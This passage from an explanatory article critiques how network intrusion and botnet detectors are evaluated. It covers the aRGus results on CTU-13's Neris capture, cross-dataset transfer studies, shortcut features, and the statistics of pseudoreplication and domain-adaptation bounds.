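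Zeek, with its default scripts, raised 14 alerts, for a recall of 0.022 and an F1 of 0.042. These are the results as *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* scores them:

| System | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aRGus | 646 | 2 | 0 | 0.9985 |
| Zeek 8.1.2 | 14 | 0 | 632 | 0.042 |
| Suricata 6.0.10 | 0 | 0 | 646 | 0 |

Zeek's 14 alerts all concerned invalid certificates, the digital documents that servers use to prove their identity. Some of the servers belonged to Microsoft Update and Google. Contacting Microsoft Update is not a sign of Neris, and the certificates may have failed because software in 2026 no longer trusts whoever issued them in 2011. The alerts count as correct only because the machine making the connections was infected. The scoring then subtracts them from the 646 flows supposedly chosen for botnet behaviour, which mixes two definitions of a malicious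 flow.

Suricata's result is good evidence that current community rules don't detect this 2011 infection. According to the paper, the maintainers retired the relevant rules. But Isidoro Román searched web archives, GitHub and bundled security software for a ruleset from August 2011 and found none, so he can't tell whether such rules ever existed.

The comparison does not support his broader conclusion that learned detection can recognise threats that signatures miss. The rules in aRGus made the 646 detections, while the forests made 12 high-confidence detections, two fewer than Zeek's default scripts. At most, the result suggests that simple rules about behaviour can flag an infected machine when no signature matches it, and even that depends on the accelerated replay. The file also contains so little harmless traffic that Suricata and Zeek had almost no chance to benefit from avoiding false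 alarms.

### The same rules on other traffic

On another recording, bigFlows, the Fast Detector flagged 2,517 of 38,064 flows (6.61%), about 400 times its rate on the Neris file. This is the best indication of how often the rules raise false alarms.

The bigFlows recording almost certainly does not come from CTU-13, although *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* says it does. It has 791,615 packets, exactly as many as a file of the same name on Tcpreplay's *Sample Captures* page, which describes that file as five minutes of real traffic from a busy private network's internet connection. The directory where CTU publishes scenario 1 lists no such file. The traffic has no labels, and Isidoro Román himself calls it only "probable benign", so some of the 2,517 alerts could be correct.

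About 1.5% of bidirectional flows in scenario 1 are botnet traffic. If the rules had perfect recall and the same 6.61% false positive rate on the whole scenario, their precision would be 0.015/(0.015 + 0.0661 × 0.985), or about 0.19, and their F1 would be about 0.32.

Even the 6.61% may be optimistic. Earlier thresholds flagged 76.8% of the same recording, bigFlows, and Isidoro Román changed them on the project's 80th day. If he chose the new ones by checking them against bigFlows, it is no longer an independent test.

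He also credits the forests with cutting false positives about 500-fold, from 2,517 to 5, but those figures are for each detector alone. The combined system keeps the higher score, so the forests can add alarms but can't cancel one that the rules raised.

aRGus nevertheless blocked nothing on bigFlows, and the scores suggest why. It blocks an address only when a flow reaches a threshold between 0.80 and 0.90, depending on the threat. The rules' mean score on Neris was 0.750, so they would typically raise an alert without causing a block. The perfect recall on Neris therefore belongs to the alerts, while the absence of false positives on bigFlows belongs to the blocks. On Neris, only the forests' 12 flows crossed the blocking thresholds. That might still be enough in practice, since aRGus blocks by source address and one correct verdict would isolate the infected machine.

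### Questions for any single-scenario score

Most of these problems are invisible in a table of F1 scores, but a reader can find them by asking a few questions about the test:

1. Which component produced the verdicts that the script counts? In a system with several detectors, each needs its own score.
2. Who selected the malicious records, by what criterion, and did they finish before the detector ran? Without a published list, nobody else can count the misses.
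3. Which machines produced the benign traffic? A false positive rate is informative only about machines and users like those in the test.
4. What would a rule that always raises an alarm score on the same file?
5. How many separate conversations, machines and infections are behind the total? Hundreds of alerts may concern one computer.
6. Did the replay keep the original timing? If not, any feature or rule based on rates or gaps needs another test at the original speed.
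7. Does the capture contain the behaviour that the detector supposedly recognised? The dataset's README is a good place to start, and the packets themselves are better.
8. Which thresholds or features did the developers change after seeing results on the test file?
9. If the paper compares several tools, did it judge all their alerts by the same labels and run them all on ordinary traffic as well?

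## Does a classifier trained on one capture work on another?

Published results range from near-perfect detection to none. Classifiers have transferred well to another recording of the same attack on the same network when their features suited that attack. On a different network, most did much worse, and some apparent successes were no better than raising an alarm on every flow.

### Between scenarios in CTU-13

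Rbot, Virut and Neris each appear in more than one CTU-13 scenario, so researchers can train on one infection and test on another while the campus, month and malware family stay the same. Delplace and colleagues trained a random forest on Rbot in scenario 3. It scored an F1 of 0.98 on held-out data from that scenario and 0.0 on Rbot in scenarios 4, 10 and 11. Another forest, trained on Virut in scenario 13, fell from 0.98 to 0.0 on scenario 5. They concluded that detecting new botnets with their method was very difficult or impossible, but in these tests each forest had been trained on the same botnet family it failed to detect.

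Ongun and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on both Neris and Rbot. Their F1 on Neris was 0.94 to 0.98. They also trained forests on two of the three Rbot scenarios (4, 10 and 11) and tested on the remaining one. The table compares their F1 scores, obtained with 936 features, with those of Delplace and colleagues, who used 22.

| Rbot scenario tested | 22 features, trained on scenario 3 | 22 features, trained on scenario 10 | 936 features, all bot traffic malicious | 936 features, only flood traffic malicious |
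|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.0 | (same scenario) | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 0.0 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Part of the explanation is that Rbot scanned for open ports in scenario 3 but flooded a victim with traffic in the other three. A forest trained on scanning is unlikely to recognise a flood. Ongun and colleagues left scenario 3 out, so their training and test data both contained floods. The type of attack can't be the whole explanation, because scenarios 4 and 10 both contain floods and the 22-feature forest still scored only 0.05 on one after training on the other.

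The features probably matter too. Delplace and colleagues summarised each source address by the number and variety of its ports and destinations, and by the durations and sizes of its flows. None of these features identifies a particular port. Their forest relied most on two median byte counts, which can differ between two floods because the attacker chose another packet size. Ongun and colleagues added the timing of connections and computed separate features for each of 17 common ports, so their forests could learn which service an attack used.

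The window length also differed, two minutes for the 22 features and 30 seconds for the 936, but this seems to have mattered much less. When Ongun and colleagues varied it on Neris, F1 was still 0.90–0.97 with two-minute windows. It fell to 0.74–0.93 only with ten-minute windows, which left few malicious examples to learn from.

Some of the scores rest on very few examples. Judging by Delplace and colleagues' published dataset sizes, scenario 11 contains about 17 malicious windows, so an F1 of 0.58 means the forest found 7 of them. Virut's scenario 5 contains about 22. But scenario 10 has about 540, and the forest trained on scenario 3 found practically none of them, so chance can't explain that result.

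Labelling had a large effect on the Rbot results. When Ongun and colleagues counted all traffic from infected machines as malicious, F1 on scenario 4 was 0.44. When they counted only the windows in which a bot attacked the known victim, F1 rose to 1.00. The narrower labels are more accurate, but they make the task easier. The bots sent the victim identical packets, so the forest had to recognise one repeated flood, and an infected machine that wasn't attacking counted as legitimate. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the forest can detect that flood, but little evidence that it can detect the infection itself.

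Summing traffic over time made transfer work for Neris. F1 on scenarios 1, 2 and 9 rose from 0.65, 0.58 and 0.80 with features of single connections to 0.98, 0.95 and 0.94 with 30-second summaries. One connection from a spam bot to a mail server looks much like any other, but dozens within half a minute are unusual. The list of single-connection features also included the timestamp and both addresses, which are specific to a recording and could have misled the forest on a different one.

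### Why port 25 gives Neris away

Ongun and colleagues also measured how much each feature contributed to the Neris forest's decisions. Of the 936 features, the eight most important all described outgoing connections on port 25 and together accounted for 49% of the total importance.

Mail servers use port 25 to pass messages to one another. An ordinary workstation sends its mail through its own organisation's server, so it has little reason to contact outside servers on that port, while a spam bot contacts many. The forest had therefore learned a real characteristic of spam bot traffic, which helps explain why it detected Neris in a scenario absent from its training data.

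A hypothetical tree flags any machine that contacts more than five outside addresses on port 25 within 30 seconds. It flags a Neris bot that contacts 40, but also the company's mail server, which contacts 60. It labels a machine with ransomware benign because the machine is copying files to a storage service over port 443 and, like almost every clean workstation, contacts nobody on port 25. The tree applies its rule correctly in all three cases, but the rule only detects machines that send a lot of mail. The real forest might still catch some ransomware through its other features, though about half of its evidence would be missing.

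The Rbot forest relied on even narrower features. The most important was the variation in timing on port 161, which the bots used for one of their floods. An attacker can pick a different port for the next flood. Three of the top eight features concerned port 138, which Windows machines use for routine announcements on a local network, so the forest may have been partly recognising Windows computers.

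### Retraining is not transfer

Ongun and colleagues concluded from these two lists of features that their framework could generalise to different attack patterns, because it found the relevant features for each botnet without an expert's help. This is a reasonable claim about the framework, but they trained a separate forest for each botnet and did not test the Neris forest on Rbot.

Delplace and colleagues used the word "generalized" in a similar way when they tested whether their success on scenario 1 extended to the other twelve scenarios. They trained a new forest on two thirds of each scenario and tested it on the rest. F1 was at least 0.95 in eight of the thirteen scenarios. The same training method therefore works for several botnets when labelled examples of each are available, but these results don't measure whether a trained forest can detect a botnet absent from its training data.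 When they tested that directly, the scores were mostly zero.

The same confusion arises with whole datasets. *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, 2022) points out that papers using several datasets commonly assess each one separately. Such a paper may report scores of 99% on five networks without testing any classifier on a network other than the one it was trained on.

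Random splits also remain in use on CTU-13. Gurappa, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *Botnet Detection on CTU-13 Using Lightweight Machine Learning Models*, pooled about 10.6 million flows and split them 70/30 at random, with the same share of botnet flows in each part. Even with the advantage of a random split, their random forest had an F1 of only 0.461 at the usual threshold of 0.5. They also report 0.544 at a threshold of 0.217, but they chose that threshold to maximise F1 on the test set. They acknowledge that a deployed system would need a separate validation set to choose the threshold.

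### On another network

Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, ran one of the broadest tests of whether classifiers work on a completely different network. They used versions of four public datasets of staged attacks (UNSW-NB15, ToN-IoT, BoT-IoT and CIC-IDS2018) that share the same 43 flow features. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the other three, so both the attacks and the benign traffic were new to the model.

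The average F1 of four supervised models fell from about 0.88 on the training dataset to about 0.32 on other datasets. Random forests fell furthest, to an average of 0.19. No model did well on every network.

The results also depended heavily on which dataset was used for training and which for testing. An Extra Tree, a relative of the random forest that picks its cut-offs partly at random, scored 0.948 when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, but 0.049 the other way round. Attacks make up 99.6% of the flows in BoT-IoT, so a rule that always raised an alarm would score 0.998 there, higher than the Extra Tree score that Layeghy and Portmann present as a case of good generalisation. On UNSW-NB15, where attacks are 4% of flows, the same rule would score 0.077, also higher than the Extra Tree's score. Much of the contrast between the Extra Tree's two scores therefore comes from the different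 proportions of attacks in the test data.

The same check is useful for two later studies. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on either UNSW-NB15 or ToN-IoT and tested them on the other, using seven shared features. Campos tested transfer between CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018, which contain largely the same types of attack on different network layouts. The table adds the score of an always-alarm rule, calculated from the share of attacks in each test set.

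| Classifier | Trained on | Tested on | F1 | F1 of always raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra Tree | UNSW-NB15 | BoT-IoT | 0.948 | 0.998 |
| Extra Tree | BoT-IoT | UNSW-NB15 | 0.049 | 0.077 |
| Logistic regression | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT | 0.875 | 0.876 |
| Random forest | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT | 0.490 | 0.876 |
| Random forest | ToN-IoT | UNSW-NB15 | 0.527 | 0.780 |
| Random forest | CIC-IDS2017 | CIC-IDS2018 | 0.776 | 0.734 |
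| Random forest | CIC-IDS2018 | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.459 | 0.329 |

(UNSW-NB15 has two different always-alarm scores because Hossain and colleagues used a version in which 64% of records are attacks.)

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, had a recall of 0.998 on ToN-IoT. Its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged more than 99% of the benign records, so the high recall came from labelling almost all traffic as an attack.

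Hossain and colleagues' random forests were 95% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% accurate on ToN-IoT when trained and tested on the same dataset, but only 38% and 40% accurate when trained on one and tested on the other. Reversing every prediction would have made the transferred forests right about 60% of the time, so some of the patterns they had learned must have indicated the opposite class on the new network. The drop overstates the effect of changing networks because the same-dataset forests used every available feature while the transferred ones had only seven, as the researchers acknowledge.

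Campos's forests are the only ones in the table that beat the always-alarm rule, and in one direction they did so narrowly. When trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data, they had a recall of 0.68 and a false positive rate of about 11%. In the reverse direction, recall was 0.40 and the false positive rate about 8%. F1 was much lower in the reverse direction, partly because the forests missed more attacks and partly because only 20% of the 2017 flows were attacks, compared with 58% of the 2018 flows. Campos had also cut the benign flows in the 2018 dataset from about 13.5 million to 2 million. With all of them restored and the same error rates, F1 on the 2018 data would fall from 0.776 to about 0.62. Both false positive rates would be too high for use on a busy network.

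Campos describes these results as a sharp drop, and they are one compared with the scores near 1 that random splits produce. But the forests lost little compared with a stricter test within one dataset, where the model never trains on the campaign it is tested on. Their best F1 in that test was 0.767 on the 2018 data and 0.519 on the 2017 data. A forest trained on the 2017 data did about as well on the 2018 data as one trained on other 2018 campaigns. Most of the forests' drop from the random-split scores therefore appears when the tested campaign is left out of training, even on the same network. XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it, lost more. Its F1 fell from 0.580 to 0.381 on the 2018 data and from 0.596 to 0.274 on the 2017 data.

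Industrial networks show a similar problem. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four small models on one dataset of connected industrial devices and tested them unchanged on two others. Good scores on the training network did not carry over. They also found that switching from a test set with equal numbers of attack and benign items to one with natural proportions could reverse which of the two new networks appeared harder.

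### Against attacks missing from the training data

A defender may have plenty of benign traffic from their own network but no examples of the next attack. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this situation with a framework they call XeNIDS. They took the benign traffic for both the training and test sets from the same home network and added attacks recorded elsewhere. They used 12 basic flow features and replaced exact ports with three broad categories. For each home network, they trained a separate random forest for each attack recorded there.

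The forests trained on CTU-13 scored an average F1 of 0.98 on its own botnets. On attacks from other datasets, they averaged 0.80 for botnets, 0.38 for denial-of-service attacks and 0.50 for everything else. The 0.80 may be too high, because it is unclear whether it excludes CTU-13's own botnets, which make up five of the eight botnet classes. According to the description of the procedure, the test included CTU-13's attacks, but according to a table caption it did not. If the average includes those five classes at 0.98, the other three averaged only about 0.50.

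This doubt doesn't affect the most interesting result, which is that forests trained on ToN-IoT scored 0.82 on botnets from two other datasets, even though ToN-IoT contains no botnet traffic. Forests trained on one large collection of denial-of-service attacks also scored above 0.98 on such attacks from other datasets, even if the published average includes their score on the collection they were trained on.

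These results contradict the claim in *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* that it was "mathematically impossible" for one classifier to generalise because its training data lacked the attacks it was tested on. Isidoro Román trained this XGBoost classifier, which is separate from the detectors tested on Neris, on the Tuesday, Thursday and Friday traffic of CIC-IDS2017. On a validation sample from those days, it had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.98. He then tested it on Wednesday's traffic, which includes the denial-of-service tools Hulk, GoldenEye and Slowloris, none of which appear on the training days. No threshold gave both a precision of at least 0.99 and a recall of at least 0.95.

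A classifier can still give an unfamiliar attack a high score if the attack's features resemble those of a familiar one. The training data don't guarantee this, but the ToN-IoT forests show that it can happen.

These results are weaker evidence that such transfer is dependable. For each unfamiliar attack, Apruzzese and colleagues tried every forest on a labelled sample and kept the one that did best, but a defender facing a new attack would have no such sample. The benign traffic was also familiar, which removes one of the main difficulties of deployment. The score of 0.82 is therefore closer to a best case than to an expected result.

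The Wednesday result is best read as one model failing on a demanding target. The training days included a distributed flood on the Friday, which Hulk may resemble because it sends requests as fast as it can. Slowloris probably doesn't resemble it, because it keeps connections open while sending very little. Separate recall figures for each tool would show whether the model failed on all of them. Errors in the dataset may also have contributed, since Campos got much better scores on held-out campaigns with the repaired version.

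### Why the scores fall

Shortcuts are the best-documented cause. Layeghy and Portmann investigated the Extra Tree that scored 0.948 in one direction and 0.049 in the other, using SHAP values, which estimate how far each feature pushed a verdict towards "attack" or "benign". The classifier depended almost entirely on the highest time-to-live (TTL) value in a flow. TTL is a counter in every packet that the sender's operating system sets, commonly to 64 or 128. Each router on the way subtracts one, so the value depends on the sending system and the number of routers crossed.

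In UNSW-NB15, high values meant attacks and low values meant benign traffic, and most of BoT-IoT happened to fit the same rule. But a tree trained on BoT-IoT treated nearly all the values in UNSW-NB15 as benign. An attacker could cross such a cut-off by running the same tool from another operating system, without changing the attack.

Removing the obvious identifiers doesn't always remove the shortcut. Hakim and colleagues expected exact port numbers to cause trouble, so they replaced them with four categories. Their best models then relied on the categories, having learned which category of port one set of attackers used. The most influential category was 96 times as common in attacks on the training network as in attacks on one of the two new networks, and 435 times as common as in attacks on the other.

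Campos suspects another shortcut in CIC-IDS2018, where classifiers were surprisingly good at detecting cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page. Analysts usually identify this attack from the text of a web request, which flow records don't contain. The classifiers may have been detecting the timing or size of the traffic from the tool that staged the attack.

Differences between flow exporters make transfer worse, but transfer can fail without them. Layeghy and Portmann used datasets in one common flow format, and F1 still fell by 0.56 on average. Even the same exporter produces different records on different networks. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a 100-megabyte file, which takes 8 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second and 800 seconds at 1 megabit per second. Some exporters also omit fields. One of the industrial datasets had no TCP flags,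 the markers that open and close connections, so Hakim and colleagues filled those features with zeros, and the classifier could not distinguish missing flags from flags that were never set.

Unfamiliar benign traffic probably makes a classifier much less accurate, because the classifier learns a boundary between benign and malicious traffic, and a change in either can put flows on the wrong side. Two studies, one by Apruzzese and colleagues and the other by Layeghy and Portmann, tested random forests on flows from the same four original datasets. The average F1 across different groups of attacks was about 0.71 with familiar benign traffic and 0.19 when the benign traffic changed as well. Other differences also favoured the higher figure, particularly the use of labelled samples to choose the best forest, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of benign traffic alone.

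A classifier can also rank new traffic fairly well but still fail because its alarm threshold no longer fits. With all bot traffic counted as malicious, the forest that Ongun and colleagues tested on Rbot scenario 4 had an AUC of 0.94, meaning that a random malicious window scored higher than a random legitimate one 94% of the time. Yet it raised an alarm on only 31% of the malicious windows. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. Choosing the right threshold would have required labelled traffic from scenario 4, which a frozen detector can't use.

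### What has improved transfer

The clearest gain came from better features. When Ongun and colleagues replaced single connections with 30-second summaries, F1 rose by 0.14 to 0.37 on the three Neris scenarios. The classifier and the training and test scenarios stayed the same, so the features are the likely reason. But the gain depended on port 25 and applied to one botnet on one campus.

There is less evidence that removing suspicious features is enough. Hakim and colleagues describe a study by Bilal and colleagues that removed all addresses and ports. Its models' class-averaged F1 still fell by up to 30 percentage points when they were trained on one dataset of industrial devices and tested on another.

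Training on attacks from several networks gave much higher F1 scores. When Apruzzese and colleagues added forests trained on the other datasets' attacks to the CTU-13 system, F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.999 on denial-of-service attacks and from 0.50 to 0.99 on the remaining types. The false positive rate stayed below 0.1%. However, the training and test flows for each added attack came from a random split of the same recording. The system could now recognise more attacks, but this test didn't show that it was any better at detecting attacks it hadn't been trained on.

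In another experiment, Apruzzese and colleagues left out all of the home network's own attacks and still got average F1 scores of at least 0.986. But all the malicious flows came from other networks and all the benign flows from home, so a forest could score well by telling the networks apart. To check for this, the team compared forests trained to detect Rbot on four home networks. If the forests had learned how Rbot behaves, they should have relied on similar features. They mostly didn't, and the team could not rule out that differences between the networks had influenced the scores. They suggest infecting machines on the home network itself with Rbot, but its control servers no longer work.

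Copying scarce data helps less. Delplace and colleagues resampled the training data of three small scenarios to ten times its original size, and F1 rose by 0.10 to 0.13. Increasing it to thirty times the original size brought almost no further gain. They also trained and tested within the same scenario each time, where the copies at least resembled the test data.

Specialised detectors are more promising. On held-out campaigns in CIC-IDS2018, Campos compared a single model that classified attacks by type with separate models for each type. Recall for distributed denial-of-service attacks was 0.2% with the single model and 68.4% with a specialised one, though about half of the specialised model's alarms were false. For infiltration, recall rose from 18.1% to 58.7%. Some of this improvement may be less useful than it looks, because attacks that the single model detected but classified as the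 wrong type also counted as misses.

Anomaly detectors need no attack examples, so they should depend less on a particular attack. In Layeghy and Portmann's tests, the detectors' average F1 fell by 0.28 on a new network, half as much as the supervised models' did. But it started lower, at about 0.70, and ended at about 0.42. The detectors' test sets contained equal numbers of attack and benign flows, so flagging every flow as an attack would score 0.67. The smaller fall therefore isn't evidence of useful detection.

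Hakim and colleagues gave their models a small amount of labelled data from the new network and found that how much performance recovered varied considerably with the type of model. This may be a sensible way to deploy a classifier, but it no longer tests transfer. It also requires labelled attacks from the new network, which a hospital that has never had a ransomware infection won't have.

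## Why do many flows from few scenarios not establish generalisation?

Suppose a random forest flags 40,551 of the 40,961 flows that CTU counted from the infected machine in Neris scenario 1. Its recall is 0.99, and the textbook standard error for a proportion, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is about 0.0005. The 95% interval runs from 0.989 to 0.991, which looks precise.

That precision applies only to further flows from the same infection, and only if the flows are independent of one another. People usually cite such a score as evidence that the forest will detect malware families absent from the test. That is a separate inference, and its strength depends on the number of families in the sample, which here is one.

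### The sampling unit

For a claim about a population, the sample size is the number of units that someone drew independently from that population. One dataset can therefore have several sample sizes:

| Population the claim is about | Sampling unit | Units in CTU-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Neris infections on that campus in August 2011 | Scenario | 3 |
| Botnet families | Family | 7 |
| Networks | Network | 1 |
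| Years | Year | 1 |

The three Neris scenarios contain 246,889 flows from the bots but only one family, even with ten infected machines in scenario 9.

Treating dependent measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates it with two rats, each measured ten times, from a population whose true mean is 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true mean. Averaging each rat's measurements first leaves two values and gives an interval of −46.3 to 119.4. Measuring the same two rats more often would keep narrowing the first interval, but narrowing the second would require more rats.

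*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* distinguishes the experimental unit, the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment, from the observational unit, the smallest entity that researchers measure. A similar distinction applies to botnet captures, even though nobody assigns treatments, because researchers measure flows but sample families or scenarios. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, warns that pseudoreplication can also lead people to apply a conclusion to the wrong population. This is the main danger with Neris, since a narrow interval around 0.99 may be roughly right for one infection but irrelevant to other families.

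This is also why Campos held out whole campaigns. He counted 286,191 bot flows in CIC-IDS2018, all from one campaign. He couldn't evaluate bots as a separate class within that dataset, because holding out the only campaign would have left no bot traffic to train on.

### How many observations the flows are worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for the information lost when observations come in clusters. Each malicious flow scores 1 if the detector flags it and 0 otherwise. Let σ² be the variance of these scores across all flows in a population of scenarios, and let *r* be the correlation between the scores of two flows from the same scenario.

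Recall on a scenario with *m* flows is the average of *m* such results. The variance of their sum has *m* terms of σ², one for each flow, and *m*(*m* − 1) terms of *r*σ², one for each ordered pair of flows. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the average:

Var(recall) = (σ²/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Independent flows would give σ²/*m*. The factor 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, known as the design effect, is therefore the amount by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing *m* by it gives the number of independent flows that would be equally informative. For the 40,961 flows of scenario 1:

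| Correlation *r* | Design effect | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40,961 |
| 0.001 | 42 | 976 |
| 0.01 | 411 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4,097 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20,481 | 2 |
| 1 | 40,961 | 1 |

The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, however large *m* becomes. If *r* is 0.1, a recording with a billion flows is equivalent to only 10 independent observations.

A correlation of 0.01 is a strong assumption. For yes-or-no results, *r* equals the variance of recall between scenarios divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is average recall. With an average of 0.7, an *r* of 0.01 means that recall typically varies by less than five percentage points between scenarios. If recall is 0.9 in half of the scenarios and 0.5 in the other half, *r* is 0.19 and scenario 1 is worth about five observations. Transfer scores in published tests have ranged from 0 to almost 1, so *r* is probably higher than 0.19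 for many detectors.

A single scenario isn't enough to estimate *r*. A hypothetical detector A has a recall of 0.99 on every family, while detector B has a recall of 0.99 on half of all families, including Neris, and 0 on the rest. For A, *r* is 0 and the 40,961 flows in scenario 1 all count as independent observations, whereas for B, *r* is 0.98 and they count as about one. Both detectors flag about 40,551 of these flows, so no analysis of the scenario 1 results could distinguish them.

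Dividing the recording into hours shows only how much recall varies during one Neris infection, which helps in judging how precisely that scenario's score is estimated. Assessing generalisation requires estimating how much recall varies between scenarios, which takes at least two scenarios and preferably many more.

### How many families could the detector still miss?

A simpler calculation counts families instead of flows, so it does not need *r*. Before the test, the researchers define what counts as detecting a family, such as raising an alarm on the infected machine within an hour. In this example, they then draw *k* families at random from the population of interest, and the detector catches them all.

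If the detector misses a share *q* of the population, the chance that it catches all *k* is (1 − *q*)^*k*. The 95% upper limit on *q* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), the value at which that chance falls to 5%.

| Families drawn, all detected | 95% upper limit on the share missed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Neris alone |
| 3 | 63% | The families in CTU-13's original test set |
| 7 | 35% | All the families in CTU-13 |
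| 10 | 26% | |
| 59 | 5% | The fewest that bring the limit below 5% |

The 95% limit for one family means that a detector that misses 95% of families would still have a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that the detector probably misses that many, only that passing rules out very few possible miss rates. The formula doesn't include the number of flows. More flows from a family can make it clearer whether the detector caught that family, but they don't increase the number of families in the sample.

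Even these limits are too favourable for existing captures, because researchers record the malware they can obtain and run, not a random sample of families. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues) notes that malware may behave differently on different systems, or not run at all. Families that shut down when they detect a virtual machine, or whose control servers are already offline, are therefore likely to be missing from captures or to show only part of their behaviour.

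An invented example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose a detector catches 40% of all families but 90% of those that run noisily in a laboratory. If all ten families in a test come from the noisy group, the detector has a 35% chance of catching every one. If it does, the formula gives an upper limit of 26% for the share of families missed, although the true share is 60%. With ten families drawn at random, the chance of catching all ten would be about one in 10,000.

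Families may also be related, and two that share code or use the same tool to contact their operators provide less information than two unrelated ones. Rossow and colleagues point out that thousands of unique malware files may represent very few families, because some families constantly change their own files. They advise researchers to balance datasets by family, explain how they chose the samples, and keep training and test families separate when the aim is to detect unfamiliar malware.

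One recording also does not necessarily represent its whole family. Rossow and colleagues report that in the Waledac botnet, infected machines behind a shared internet address mostly sent spam, while those with public addresses relayed traffic for the others. A capture of only one kind of machine would have missed much of what Waledac did.

The sample's age makes it even less representative. A sample of botnets from 2011 could not have included a ransomware family that appeared in 2025, so Neris provides no sample of modern ransomware.

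### Training on few scenarios

Training on few families has limits similar to those calculated above for testing on few. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) derived such limits in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* A domain here is a source of labelled data with its own distribution, such as one infection on one network. They assume that some classifier does reasonably well in every domain, then ask how many randomly drawn domains an algorithm needs to find a classifier that does well in nearly all the others.

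With *n* training domains, their method leaves a share of domains with too high an error that is at most on the order of

(*d* log² *n* + log(1/δ)) / *n*

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails and *d* measures how freely the available classifiers can succeed in some domains while failing in others. Each domain must supply enough data to measure a classifier's error there accurately, but beyond that point extra data don't improve the guarantee. With *n* = 1 it is empty. Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so for some collections of domains no cleverer algorithm could do much better.

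Their paper also shows how pooling can mislead. One classifier has an error of 0.3 in every domain, and another has an error of 0 in half of the domains and 0.5 in the rest. Ordinary training on the pooled data picks the second because its average error is 0.25, although it is no better than guessing in half of the domains. Pooling flows from several botnets carries the same risk, particularly if one botnet supplies most of the flows.

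### Can a measured difference between networks replace more scenarios?

A defender might hope to avoid sampling many networks by measuring how far one new network differs from the training network. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind. It applies to every classifier in a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, it is:

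target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Source error is the share of wrong verdicts on the training network, which the defender can estimate from held-out labelled flows.

The divergence compares the two networks' traffic. Two classifiers in the class may disagree on a different share of flows on each network, and half the divergence is the largest difference between those shares for any pair. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of the old network's flows and 45% of the new one's, half the divergence is at least 0.40. Estimating the divergence requires traffic from both networks but no labels.

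The last term, λ, is the lowest summed error on the two networks that any single classifier in the class can achieve. Concept shift makes λ large because the same features then correspond to different labels on the two networks. Adaptation may then fail even if the divergence is zero (*A survey on domain adaptation theory*, 2020). Estimating λ requires labels from the new network, and Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough of these labels would not need to adapt an old classifier.

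The theorem is correct, but it is a poor way to certify an intrusion detector because it defines error as the share of all verdicts that are wrong. On the bidirectional flows of scenario 1, a detector that never raised an alarm would have an error of only about 0.015. To rule out even that detector, the whole right-hand side would have to be below 0.015.

The allowance for sampling error alone can be far larger. Ben-David and colleagues give it as 4√((2*D* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ))/*m*), where *m* is now the number of unlabelled flows from each network and *D* is the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. A linear classifier on 26 features has a *D* of 27, so with 40,961 flows from each network and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.49. Reducing it to 0.01 would take roughly 170 million independent flows from each network. A random forest would need more because it is much more flexible.

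Ben-David and colleagues didn't present their numbers as guarantees either. They tested the theory by training classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one type of product and applying them to reviews of another. With clothing as the target and books or DVDs as the source, their distance estimate alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss. The estimate was still useful for comparing sources, since more distant ones led to higher error.

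Later bounds have similar problems. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 of them, 22 of which contain a term that nobody can estimate without labels from the target. None of the original papers had calculated its complete bound. They then computed four bounds for neural networks that classified digits and X-rays. All four exceeded 1, and so guaranteed nothing, until the researchers used part of the training data to tighten them. Some then became informative, but under favourable assumptions, including that every kind of input in the target could also occur in the source, which may well be false for a new malware family.

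Unlabelled traffic from a hospital that has never had a ransomware infection contains no ransomware, so the measured divergence reflects only the hospital's ordinary traffic. Apart from the source error, the bound is also the same whichever network is used for training, but Layeghy and Portmann found that swapping the training and test networks could change the F1 score drastically.

### When one scenario is enough

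Sometimes a shared mechanism justifies generalising from a few cases. Ben-David and colleagues could reasonably treat λ as negligible for product reviews, because praise uses many of the same words whether the product is a book or a saucepan. They based that assumption on knowledge of language, not on the number of reviews. In the framework of Dwork and colleagues, a few domains can also be enough if they are all sufficiently similar.

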